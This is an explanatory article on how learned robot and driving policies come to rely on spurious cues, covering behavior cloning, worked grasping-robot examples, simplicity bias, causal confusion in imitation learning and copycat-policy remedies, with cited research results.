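# Spurious correlations between features and actions in learned policies, and why decorrelating features is hard

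## What it means for a policy to rely on the wrong cue

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a function that takes an agent's observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and returns an action. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a video game character. When observations are complicated, engineers usually fit the policy to data instead of writing it by hand. A fitted policy can base its actions on a spurious cue, which is a property of the scene that merely accompanied the right action in training. The policy performs well as long as the cue and the right action occur together, but its training scores may not show that it will fail when they no longer do.

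One common way to fit a policy is behavior cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) traces back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. An expert, often a person, performs the task while a recorder stores each observation s together with the action a that the expert took. The learner then searches a class of functions Π for the policy π that best predicts those actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write this as

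π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[ℓ(π(s), a)],

where the average runs over the recorded demonstrations and the loss ℓ penalises a mismatch between the policy's action and the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, with actions in the place of labels. No term in the formula represents the expert's reasons. Any feature that helps to predict the action lowers the loss, whether or not the expert paid attention to it.

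Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent tries actions, receives a reward that measures how good each action was in a given state, and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many algorithms train on examples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the buffer's contents as generated by a mixture of the agent's earlier policies. Such an agent therefore also learns from a dataset, though one it collected itself, and picks up data with whatever regularities its environment and earlier policies produced.

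A feature is one measurable property of the observation, such as an object's weight, its height above the floor or the colour of the wall behind it. When the observation is a camera image, a neural network called an encoder first compresses the pixels into a short list of numbers, and each number is also a feature. One number might track the angle of a robot's arm, while others may mix several properties of the scene, and none of them is labelled.

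### The grasping robot

*Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that grasps objects. Heavier objects more often lie at lower heights, which could mislead the robot into setting its force by height. This example is not an experiment, but it is simple enough to work through exactly.

Suppose the robot has two fingers and holds an object by friction. If each finger presses with force F, the object stays in the grip when 2μF is at least mg, where m is the object's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. The force needed is proportional to the object's weight and does not depend on which shelf it is on. Weight is the relevant cue, meaning a feature that the right action depends on. But in a warehouse where people put heavy crates at the bottom, height also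 predicts the force quite well. A robot that had learned to rely on height would grip a heavy crate on a high shelf too weakly and drop it, and it might crush a carton of eggs left on the floor.

### Correlation, dependence and causation

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) distinguishes a broad sense of correlation from a narrow one. In the broad sense, two quantities correlate when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. For example, as the temperature falls in Montréal, fewer people drink their morning coffee on a café terrace. In the narrow sense, correlation is a particular measure of the strength of a relationship, such as Pearson's coefficient, which captures only linear relationships.

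Statistical dependence is more general than correlation. Two features are independent if the probability of every pair of values equals the product of the separate probabilities, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y), and dependent otherwise. Consider a cable in a robot's joint that stretches by the same amount whether the joint turns left or right. If left and right turns are equally common, Pearson's coefficient between angle and stretch is zero, even though the angle completely determines the stretch. A method that only drives this coefficient to zero can therefore leave features strongly dependent.

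Causation concerns what happens when someone intervenes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading x is a good guide to the boiler pressure y, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure stays the same. In symbols, P(y | do(x)) = P(y), where do(x) means setting x by hand. P(y | x), the distribution of pressure given an observed reading x, is different.

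Two quantities can also correlate because a third one drives both. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night sky because both follow the phase of the moon, so changing the tide would not change the sky's brightness. The grasping robot's data have the same structure, since an object's weight influences where people put it and also determines how hard the expert grips. Here a human habit creates the correlation, much as in an example by Kaddour and colleagues, where a doctor gives expensive treatments to the sickest patients. Expensive treatments then correlate with poor outcomes even if they work as well as cheap ones.

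### Three relations, one of which does harm

Weight and height correlate in the warehouse because of how people stack the shelves, and they would correlate even if no robot worked there. This correlation between features is harmless by itself.

Height and force correlate in the demonstrations because height correlates with weight. If the expert applies a force F = c·m, with c constant, and height is h, then Cov(h, F) = c·Cov(h, m). This correlation is not a fault either, and it may even help a learner, since height supplies additional information about weight when the robot's estimate of weight is noisy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a trade-off between the spurious correlation that a regression model learns and its test loss, which implies that learning such correlations can improve performance on data distributed like the training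 data. Kaddour and colleagues likewise argue that it would be wasteful for a model to ignore these associations unless someone forces it to.

The third relation is the one inside the learned policy. Suppose the policy computes its force as a·m + b·h plus a constant. The coefficient b is the change in force per unit of height for the same object, and for the fingers' grip its correct value is zero. If b is not zero, raising an object by Δh changes the force by b·Δh even though the required force stays the same. Only this relation can make the robot err, and it does so only when the policy uses height and an object's height and weight no longer follow the pattern in the training data.

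A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that the policy uses it. A policy trained on data from a warehouse where height predicts weight almost perfectly can still have b = 0. The direct test is to intervene by putting the same crate on several shelves and recording the force. More demonstrations from the same warehouse are a much weaker test, because few of them separate the two features. The distinction also matters for remedies, because decorrelation, which removes statistical dependence between features, often changes the relation between weight and height in the training data, in the hope that the learner will then have no reason to give height a role of its own.

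### Spurious relative to which changes?

The change that exposes the robot's mistake is usually a covariate shift, in which the frequencies of feature values change but the relation between the features and the right action does not. If a new manager puts the heavy crates on the upper shelves, the robot meets combinations of weight and height that were rare in training, but the right force for each combination stays the same. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) finds that covariate shift alone, without any change in that relation, is enough for a model's learned features to include spurious ones or miss robust ones.

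In tasks with many steps, the policy can itself cause the shift. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has learned to predict its next action from its previous one, because human drivers who are braking usually keep braking. If the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the input for its next decision, and the car keeps braking in situations that the human drivers never demonstrated.

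If the robot cannot perceive weight at all, height is its only clue to the right force. Rearranging the shelves then changes the relation between height and the right force, so this is no longer a covariate shift in what the robot observes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows why methods built for covariate shift cannot help here. They change how much each observation counts in training, but the bias lies in the relation between observation and action. The bias is also hard to notice. In a small example from the same paper, two policies with this bias scored 0.721 and 0.688 under training conditions, compared with 0.750 for the expert, and gaps of this size are comparable to evaluation noise.

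A learned policy can rely on the wrong cue even when it observes the right one, as when a robot that observes the weight goes by height instead. Spencer and colleagues note that behavior cloning recovers the expert's rule when all variables are observable, but only with unlimited data that cover every situation. They attribute many practical failures to finite data, or to a class of functions that does not contain the expert's rule. Kaddour and colleagues' simplified answer, that spurious relationships become a problem when the common cause is unobserved, is therefore too narrow for learned policies.

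Whether height is a spurious cue depends on the conditions the robot will meet. If nobody ever rearranges the warehouse, height remains a useful guide to force. A statistician would still call the correlation spurious because it isn't causal, but machine learning researchers more often judge a correlation by whether it generalizes to new data. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that 126 used this standard, while only 12 relied on a causal definition. They complain that authors rarely specify which new data they have in mind. Any correlation fails under some possible distribution, so requiring cues to hold under all distributions would make every cue spurious. Even weight would count as spurious, because oil on the robot's fingers changes μ and therefore the force that each kilogram requires.

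To claim that a cue is spurious, researchers therefore have to specify the changes in question. They often do this by listing environments, which are sources of data that each have their own distribution of features, such as one warehouse, one video background, or one configuration of the robot. A cue is spurious with respect to a set of environments if it is linked to the right action only through its correlation with a relevant cue, and that correlation does not hold in every environment in the set.

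### When the cue is partly relevant

The robot needs height to reach the object, so deleting height from its input is not a workable fix. The same feature can be irrelevant to one component of an action and necessary for another. Here, height should affect where the hand goes but not how hard the fingers press.

The motor in the robot's shoulder is a harder case. Ignoring the weight of the arm itself, the torque needed to hold an object is m·g·r, where r is the horizontal distance from the shoulder to the object. This distance is large when the arm is stretched straight out and small when it hangs down. The object's height affects the arm's posture, and therefore the correct torque, but it also correlates with the object's weight. A policy fitted to such data can use height both correctly, to adjust for leverage, and incorrectly, as a stand-in for weight. Putting the same crate on several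 shelves is no longer a simple test, because the torque should change with height and it is hard to say by how much.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) analyse the same difficulty in text in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. The name of a film's director may correlate with favourable reviews, but replacing it does not change whether a review is favourable. The word "not" may correlate with unfavourable reviews, but a reader needs it to understand them. The paper distinguishes the two cases by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature took another value while the rest of the example stayed the same. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. The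 word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. Height is similar for the shoulder's torque, because the right torque changes with height but is not determined by height alone.

Deleting a feature has very different effects in the two cases. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. They then erased information about a chosen feature from the model's internal representation, step by step. One feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added mostly to examples of a single class. Erasing it did not significantly change accuracy. The other was the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which does bear on the answer. After about 300 steps, most of the information about overlap was gone, and accuracy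 on the hardest group of examples had dropped sharply. The experiment was on language rather than robots, but their explanation carries over. Overlap acts in combination with other features, and erasing it destroys the combination. Similarly, height affects torque through the product of m and r, and a policy without access to height cannot compute r.

Huang and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that train a policy to ignore whatever varies between environments. These methods suit a changing video background. But if the length of the robot's arm varies, the best action varies too, and a representation that leaves out the length may lack the information needed to choose it.

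Removing a feature can increase error even when the feature is irrelevant to the action. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) cites two known reasons. The relevant features may be too noisy to predict well on their own, or removing the spurious feature may damage them. The paper then shows that error can rise even when neither reason applies, using a noiseless linear regression in which the relevant features fully determine the target and the spurious feature is a linear combination of them. This happens because the model has more parameters than the data can determine, so it learns a different solution when the spurious feature is removed. Whether removal helps or hurts depends on the test distribution.

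The policy should therefore vary the shoulder motor's torque with height exactly as much as leverage requires. The clearest evidence of how much that is comes from objects of equal weight at different heights, which are scarce in a warehouse that keeps its heavy crates at the bottom.

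## Why training data can favour the wrong cue

A linear policy for the fingers' grip shows how much harm this scarcity does. Let W be an object's weight and H its height, both standardised (shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1). On a suitable scale, with 0 as the average force, the right force F equals W. The policy outputs aW + bH, so the correct coefficients are a = 1 and b = 0. Behavior cloning with a squared-error loss chooses the a and b that minimise the mean squared difference between the policy's force and the expert's. The numbers in the next four examples are calculated from assumed values, not measured on a robot.

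### When height mirrors weight exactly

Suppose that H = −W for every object in the warehouse. The policy then outputs (a − b)W, which is right whenever a − b = 1. The coefficients (a, b) could be (1, 0), which uses only weight, (0, −1), which uses only height, or (0.5, −0.5), which uses both equally. All three fit every demonstration exactly. Each row of the data matrix holds the W and H of one demonstration, so it is a multiple of (1, −1). Adding any multiple of (1, 1) to the coefficients therefore changes no prediction on these data. These multiples of (1, 1) make up the null space of the matrix, and statisticians call coefficients non-identifiable when the data don't determine them. More demonstrations from the same warehouse would only add more multiples of (1, −1), so they wouldn't determine the coefficients either. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), which presents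 a method for human teachers to point out what matters, gives a similar argument for a robot arm that always saw a coffee cup next to a bowl.

Training still returns one particular pair of coefficients, and which pair it returns can depend on details as minor as the units of measurement. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For this policy every step is a multiple of (1, −1), so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, −0.5). If an engineer records height in units that make its numbers three times as large, the same procedure ends at (0.1, −0.3), and height then accounts for nine tenths of the force, even though the warehouse and the expert have not changed.

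The choice of pair matters once the objects are rearranged. If someone moves the heavy objects to the top shelves, so that H = W, the pair (0.5, −0.5) outputs 0 for every object, and the robot grips a crate of bricks and a carton of eggs with the same average force.

### When the correlation is strong but imperfect

Dai and colleagues say that any non-zero correlation between inputs produces a null space, but only exact linear dependence does. Enough demonstrations will lead to a = 1 and b = 0 if the correlation ρ between weight and height lies strictly between −1 and 1, the robot measures weight exactly, and the right rule is linear.

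How many are enough depends on ρ. Suppose the expert's force varies around the right value with variance σ², and the robot has n demonstrations. Least squares gives the coefficients a covariance matrix of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the data matrix. For standardised features XᵀX is approximately n times the matrix with rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1). Inverting it gives each coefficient a variance of

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)).

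The variance is about 5 times what it would be without correlation at ρ = −0.9, about 50 times at −0.99 and about 500 times at −0.999. The robot needs that many times as many demonstrations to reach the same precision.

With 100 demonstrations, σ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.99, the coefficient on height has a standard deviation of about 0.35 around its correct value of zero. This barely raises the expected squared error on new objects from the same warehouse, which is about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for a perfect policy. The effects of the errors in a and b nearly cancel as long as height stays strongly correlated with weight. If height becomes unrelated to weight, the expected squared error doubles to about 0.50.

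Training time matters too. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. At ρ = −0.99, it adjusts the coefficients 199 times faster along (1, −1), where the two cues agree, than along (1, 1), which separates them. Stopping early therefore tends to leave the policy near (0.5, −0.5), even if longer training on the same data would have brought it to (1, 0).

### When the scale is noisy

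Now suppose the robot cannot measure weight exactly. It reads M = W + ε, where the noise ε has variance 0.5 and is independent of both weight and height. Let ρ be −0.9, and let the expert apply exactly the right force. The policy outputs aM + bH.

The measured weight has variance 1.5, its covariance with height is −0.9, and its covariance with the force is 1. The covariance of height with the force is −0.9. Setting the derivatives of the mean squared error to zero gives two equations:

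1.5a − 0.9b = 1

−0.9a + b = −0.9

The second equation gives b = 0.9a − 0.9. Substituting this into the first leaves 0.69a = 0.19, so a ≈ 0.28 and b ≈ −0.65. The policy relies more on height than on the scale.

Its error on an object is (1 − a)W − aε − bH. If the correlation between weight and height is r when the robot is in use, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + 0.5a² + b² − 2(1 − a)b·r ≈ 0.99 + 0.95r.

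A policy that uses only the measured weight has a = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, and its error is (1/3)² + 0.5·(2/3)² ≈ 0.33 for every r.

| Correlation of weight and height in use | Policy with measured weight and height | Policy with measured weight alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9, as in training | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| +0.9, reversed | 1.84 | 0.33 |

A robot that applied the average force to everything would score 1. The policy that uses height therefore performs very well in the old warehouse, about as well as this baseline once the correlation vanishes, and worse than the baseline when the correlation reverses. It outperforms the other policy as long as r is below about −0.69, so a mild rearrangement would do no harm.

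More data cannot help, because these coefficients are already the best possible for the training distribution. Rearranging the shelves is then more than a covariate shift, as it is for a robot that cannot perceive weight.

Data from several warehouses would expose the problem, because the best coefficients change with r. They are 0.67 and 0 when r = 0, and 0.28 and +0.65 when r = +0.9. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) builds on the principle that regression coefficients must stay stable across settings. In this example, only the policy without height satisfies that principle.

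### When the model is too simple

A policy can also come to depend on height when the robot measures weight perfectly but the policy cannot express the right rule. Suppose the expert adds a safety margin that grows with weight, applying 1, 4 and 9 units of force to crates of 1, 2 and 3 kg. The two lighter crates stand on an upper shelf, with H = 1, and the heaviest stands on the floor, with H = 0. These are raw values, so the policy includes a constant, giving aW + bH + c.

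A linear function of weight can't fit 1, 4 and 9 exactly, so the best policy without height has a mean squared error of 0.22. With height included, a = 3, b = −2 and c = 0 give exactly 1, 4 and 9, because height compensates for the curve that a linear function of weight can't represent. If someone moves the 3 kg crate to the upper shelf, the policy applies 7 units instead of 9 and may drop it. If a 1 kg crate is on the floor, the policy applies 3 units instead of 1.

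Adding W² to the inputs would let the policy express the right rule. But three crates are too few to determine four coefficients, so the data would again not settle how the policy uses height. If every weight appeared equally often on both shelves, even the simple linear policy would give height a coefficient of zero. Moving the crates or reweighting the training examples could achieve this balance.

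### Why networks favour the easier feature

A large neural network can usually express the right rule, along with many other functions that fit the training data equally well. As with the mirrored heights, the training procedure determines which of these functions the network learns. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each step from a small batch of examples), to produce simple functions.

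*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 such images all reached 100% accuracy. Randomly shuffling the photographs across images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the classes. The photographs were still informative, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

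The bias can persist even when the simple feature is the poorer guide. In a synthetic dataset, a single cut on one coordinate predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates predicted it perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. Small networks trained on all the coordinates reached a test accuracy of about 95%, which fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple coordinate. The same networks reached 100% when trained without it. Relying on the easy cue therefore raised the error even on data like the training data, whereas relying on the noisy scale lowered the error on such data.

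One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In an experiment from that paper, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened those of cats before training, then tested the network on unaltered pictures. They found that learning the brightness cue had hindered the learning of other cues. The loss function shows how this can happen. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output f, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and the strength of the learning signal from that example is 1/(1 + e^(yf)). This is 0.5 at the start, when f = 0. Once brightness alone has pushed yf to 5, it is about 0.007, so the example provides roughly 75 times less signal for learning other cues, such as the shape of the animal's ears.

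In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss, so it applies more closely to a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions than to one trained with squared error to output a continuous force.

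A spurious cue can dominate learning despite being less reliable than the relevant cue if it is strong enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a perfectly reliable relevant cue of strength β_c and a spurious cue of strength β_s that agrees with the label with probability α. The spurious cue dominates learning when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. When training starts from zero, each side of this inequality is proportional to the first gradient step for that cue's coefficient. A spurious cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time therefore dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the relevant one.

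### When the easy feature does not win

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They used synthetic data with a core feature of 90% predictivity and varied the predictivity and amplitude of a shortcut. Some reliance on the shortcut is optimal when the features are correlated, so they measured bias relative to the best possible classifier. Networks relied too much on a shortcut with 85% predictivity when its amplitude was 64 times that of the core feature, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively unbiased, which is consistent with the regression examples, where rescaling height changes the final least-squares policy only if the correlation is perfect.

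The training algorithm can strengthen or weaken a network's preference for simple features. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. They prove that, in a two-layer network on synthetic data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one of two features, while a simplified Adam learns a bent boundary based on both. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations. These results might suggest that engineers should avoid optimizers with a simplicity bias.

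Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where that advice fails. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all directions of a weight update equally large. In their analysis, it learns features at the same time, whereas SGD learns them one by one, strongest first. SGD's bias towards the strongest feature helps when that feature is the relevant one. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, the SGD network relied more on the digit's shape and the Muon network more on the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better.

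The amount of data matters as well, though more is not always better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. A rule p then has the cost

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the rule, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to the rule's imperfect predictions. With few examples the simple rule is cheaper, and with many the accurate one is. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. When colour was the simple but less reliable cue, more data moved networks from colour to shape. They then added watermarks that were hard to learn but more predictive than shape in the training environments. In this experiment more data eventually moved the networks away from shape to the watermarks,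 which would fail elsewhere. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes rules that each use separate features, though, and real networks changed over gradually.

Even the result on digits and photographs can be interpreted another way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same task and reports that the top-ranked components of trained networks do respond to the photographs, so a network may have learned a cue that does not affect its final predictions. All of this work concerns classifiers, mostly on data whose designers knew both cues in advance. It is therefore stronger evidence that the preference exists than for any estimate of how often it affects robots.

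### Why held-out error misses the problem, and what reveals it

Engineers usually judge a policy on held-out demonstrations. If these come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same correlation, so a low error on them cannot show which cue the policy uses. With mirrored heights, every pair with a − b = 1 has zero held-out error. With the noisy scale, an engineer comparing the two policies would pick the one that relies on height, because its held-out error is 0.14 and the other's is 0.33.

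A test can separate the cues only if it varies one while holding the other fixed, or at least breaks the link between them. Pezeshki and colleagues broke the link with the reversed-correlation test on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of the images in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and 10% in the test data. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test.

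This failure does not require simplicity bias. Colour was a more reliable cue than shape in training, so even an ideal statistician with unlimited training data would have followed colour wherever the two disagreed. This case resembles the noisy scale, with mislabelled digits in place of noisy readings.

A single score under reversal also leaves open what the network has learned. Pezeshki and colleagues trained another network with a penalty on large outputs, which is meant to keep one feature from starving the rest, and it reached 68.4% under reversal. That might look like a network that ignores colour. But when they erased the digits and left only the reversed colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The second one had learned colour too, and shape merely outweighed it when both were present. (They tuned the methods with access to the test environment, so these scores are not a fair estimate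 of performance on unseen data.)

Dragutinović and colleagues put the two cues in conflict by pairing each digit with the pixel that belongs to another digit. They then score each prediction separately against the shape and the pixel, and no prediction can match both. Hermann and colleagues test their models on every combination of 30 values of each feature. They can therefore also check whether the influence of one cue depends on the value of the other, which a single reversal would not let them do.

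The engineer can extend the grasping robot's test of one crate on several shelves by using identical-looking crates with three different fillings and testing each on every shelf. Comparing fillings on the same shelf then isolates the effect of weight as well. The test would also expose the policy that used height to approximate squared weight, because its force would drop by 2 units whenever a crate moved from the floor to the upper shelf.

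The crates need to look alike because the test can't distinguish between cues that vary together. If the heavier crates were also darker, a robot that set its force by their colour would pass.

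## How imitation learners copy an expert for the wrong reason

In many control tasks, the expert creates the misleading correlation during the demonstration, because each action changes what the camera records next. A dashboard light, or the difference between two video frames, can reveal what the expert did a moment ago. Experts usually repeat their last action, as when a driver keeps braking, so these traces predict the next action well.

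*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gave the name "causal confusion" to an imitator's reliance on features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them.

### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates this error with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Model A receives images of the road ahead and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but model B drives well on the road while model A drives poorly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

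An extra input cannot raise the lowest training loss that a learner could reach, since the learner could always ignore it. The brake light makes a low loss easier to reach. If the light appears one frame after the driver starts to brake, the rule "brake when the light is on" gives the wrong action only when braking starts or stops. Held-out recordings contain the same pattern. On the road, however, the policy's own actions control the light:

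1. A pedestrian steps into the street. The car is not braking, so the light is off.
2. The policy receives an image with the light off and does not brake.
3. Because the car has not braked, the light is off in the next image too.
4. The same thing happens at every step until the car reaches the pedestrian.

Partial reliance on past actions also does harm. For illustration, suppose the right brake pressure s jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, and a policy outputs 0.1s plus 0.9 times the previous pressure. On a recording, the previous pressure is the expert's, so the policy outputs 0.1 at the first step and exactly 1 at every later step. On the road, the previous pressure is the policy's own last output, so it outputs 0.1, 0.19, 0.27 and so on, and passes 0.9 only at the 22nd step, which takes about two seconds at ten decisions a second. Its errors add up to 9 on the road, compared with 0.9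 on the recording.

### What happens when the previous action is visible

To test for this effect, de Haan and colleagues deliberately added the expert's previous action to the observations in five tasks: driving a simulated car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In this confounded version of each task, the previous action appeared either as an extra number or as a symbol printed on the game image. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images were unaltered.

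All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that didn't, but scored worse in play.

The paper also reproduces driving results by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. Adding this history improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out data. When the policies drove in the game, however, the average distance was 145 with the history and 269 without it, and the average number of collisions was 6.5 rather than 3.4, though with a large spread. Ordinary overfitting would also have worsened the held-out error. The comparison does not show which part of the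 history misled the policy.

### Finding the causes by acting

Recorded data alone may not separate causes from other features. In the confounded MountainCar task, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. Causal discovery algorithms therefore test whether a feature still carries information about the action once the past is known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state of such a system. An algorithm using this test would wrongly rule out even the true causes.

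De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner act. For n features, they define a mask G of n zeros and ones and train a single network

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X ⊙ G sets the masked features to zero. Because each training step uses a random mask, the network learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features. With 30 features that is over a billion policies, far too many to try. The method instead runs a policy with one sampled mask for an episode, records the total reward, and repeats this with other masks. A linear regression of reward on the mask entries estimates how much each feature helps, and later episodes favour the helpful ones. In a variant without rewards, an expert labels the states where the masked policies disagree most.

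On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct features within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy trained on compressed images without the printed action. The variant with expert labels worked on the two control tasks but failed on the Atari games.

The method needs a disentangled representation, in which separate coordinates carry separate factors of the scene. Mixing MountainCar's features with a random rotation lowered the final reward from −137 to −145 when the method chose its mask by running episodes, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert labels. The mask also keeps or removes each coordinate completely, which doesn't suit a cue that is only partly relevant, as height is to the robot's shoulder motor.

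### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) argues that many reported cases of causal confusion involve one cue, the expert's previous action. The paper predicts that a policy will copy this action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from the observation history.

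One example is a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. Over 200 frames, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action makes one mistake, when the light changes, so it is right about 99.5% of the time. But when the policy drives the car itself, its previous action is always braking, so the car never starts. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem in a 2019 study of self-driving, and de Haan and colleagues cite that study as confirming that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving.

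To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, both for the expert and for an imitator in six simulated robot tasks. The imitator received joint positions from the last two frames but not velocities, so it needed the earlier frame to estimate how fast the robot was moving. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. A simulated walker fell because one knee stayed extended, and some policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never moved from their starting position.

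| Task | Expert's prediction error ÷ imitator's | Reward, plain imitator | Reward with the remedy | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Across the tasks, imitators with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, although six data points are weak evidence for a general relationship. The plain imitator still benefited from history in five of the six tasks, doing better with two frames than with one.

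### Removing the excess information about past actions

The remedy in the table keeps the history but filters it. An encoder turns the observations into a list of numbers e_t, from which the policy computes the action a_t. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from e_t, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction difficult.

The previous action has much in common with the action that the policy must predict, so removing everything about it would also remove information the policy needs. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current expert action. The encoder then maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), the uncertainty that remains about the previous action when e_t and the current action are known. Deleting information that the two actions share does not increase this uncertainty. An information bottleneck penalty also limits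 how much information e_t can carry in total.

In Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck removed nearly all the excess information about the previous action. The error on held-out demonstrations rose to more than ten times the plain imitator's, but the reward also rose, from 293 to 683.

The full method still performed far worse than the expert in several tasks, and Wen and colleagues report that it did not significantly improve performance on images. DAgger, which queries the expert for the right action in states the imitator has reached, did better in all six tasks, but it needed 1,000 queries in five of them and 500,000 in Humanoid.

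Adversarial training can be unstable, because two networks pursue opposite goals. Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, replace the adversary with a penalty that they can compute directly. They require the imitator's action to be independent of the expert's previous action, given the expert's current action:

a_t(imitator) ⊥ a_{t−1}(expert) | a_t(expert).

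In the traffic light frames where the expert accelerates, a copycat brakes in the frame just after the light changes and accelerates in the others. Its action still depends on the previous action, which violates the condition. A policy that always matched the expert would satisfy it.

The penalty uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. With suitable kernels, its exact value is zero only when the conditional independence holds, so unlike Pearson's coefficient it also detects nonlinear dependence. Seo and colleagues apply it to the encoder's output and prove that if the conditional independence holds for that output, it also holds for the imitator's action. They minimise the usual imitation loss plus α times the penalty.

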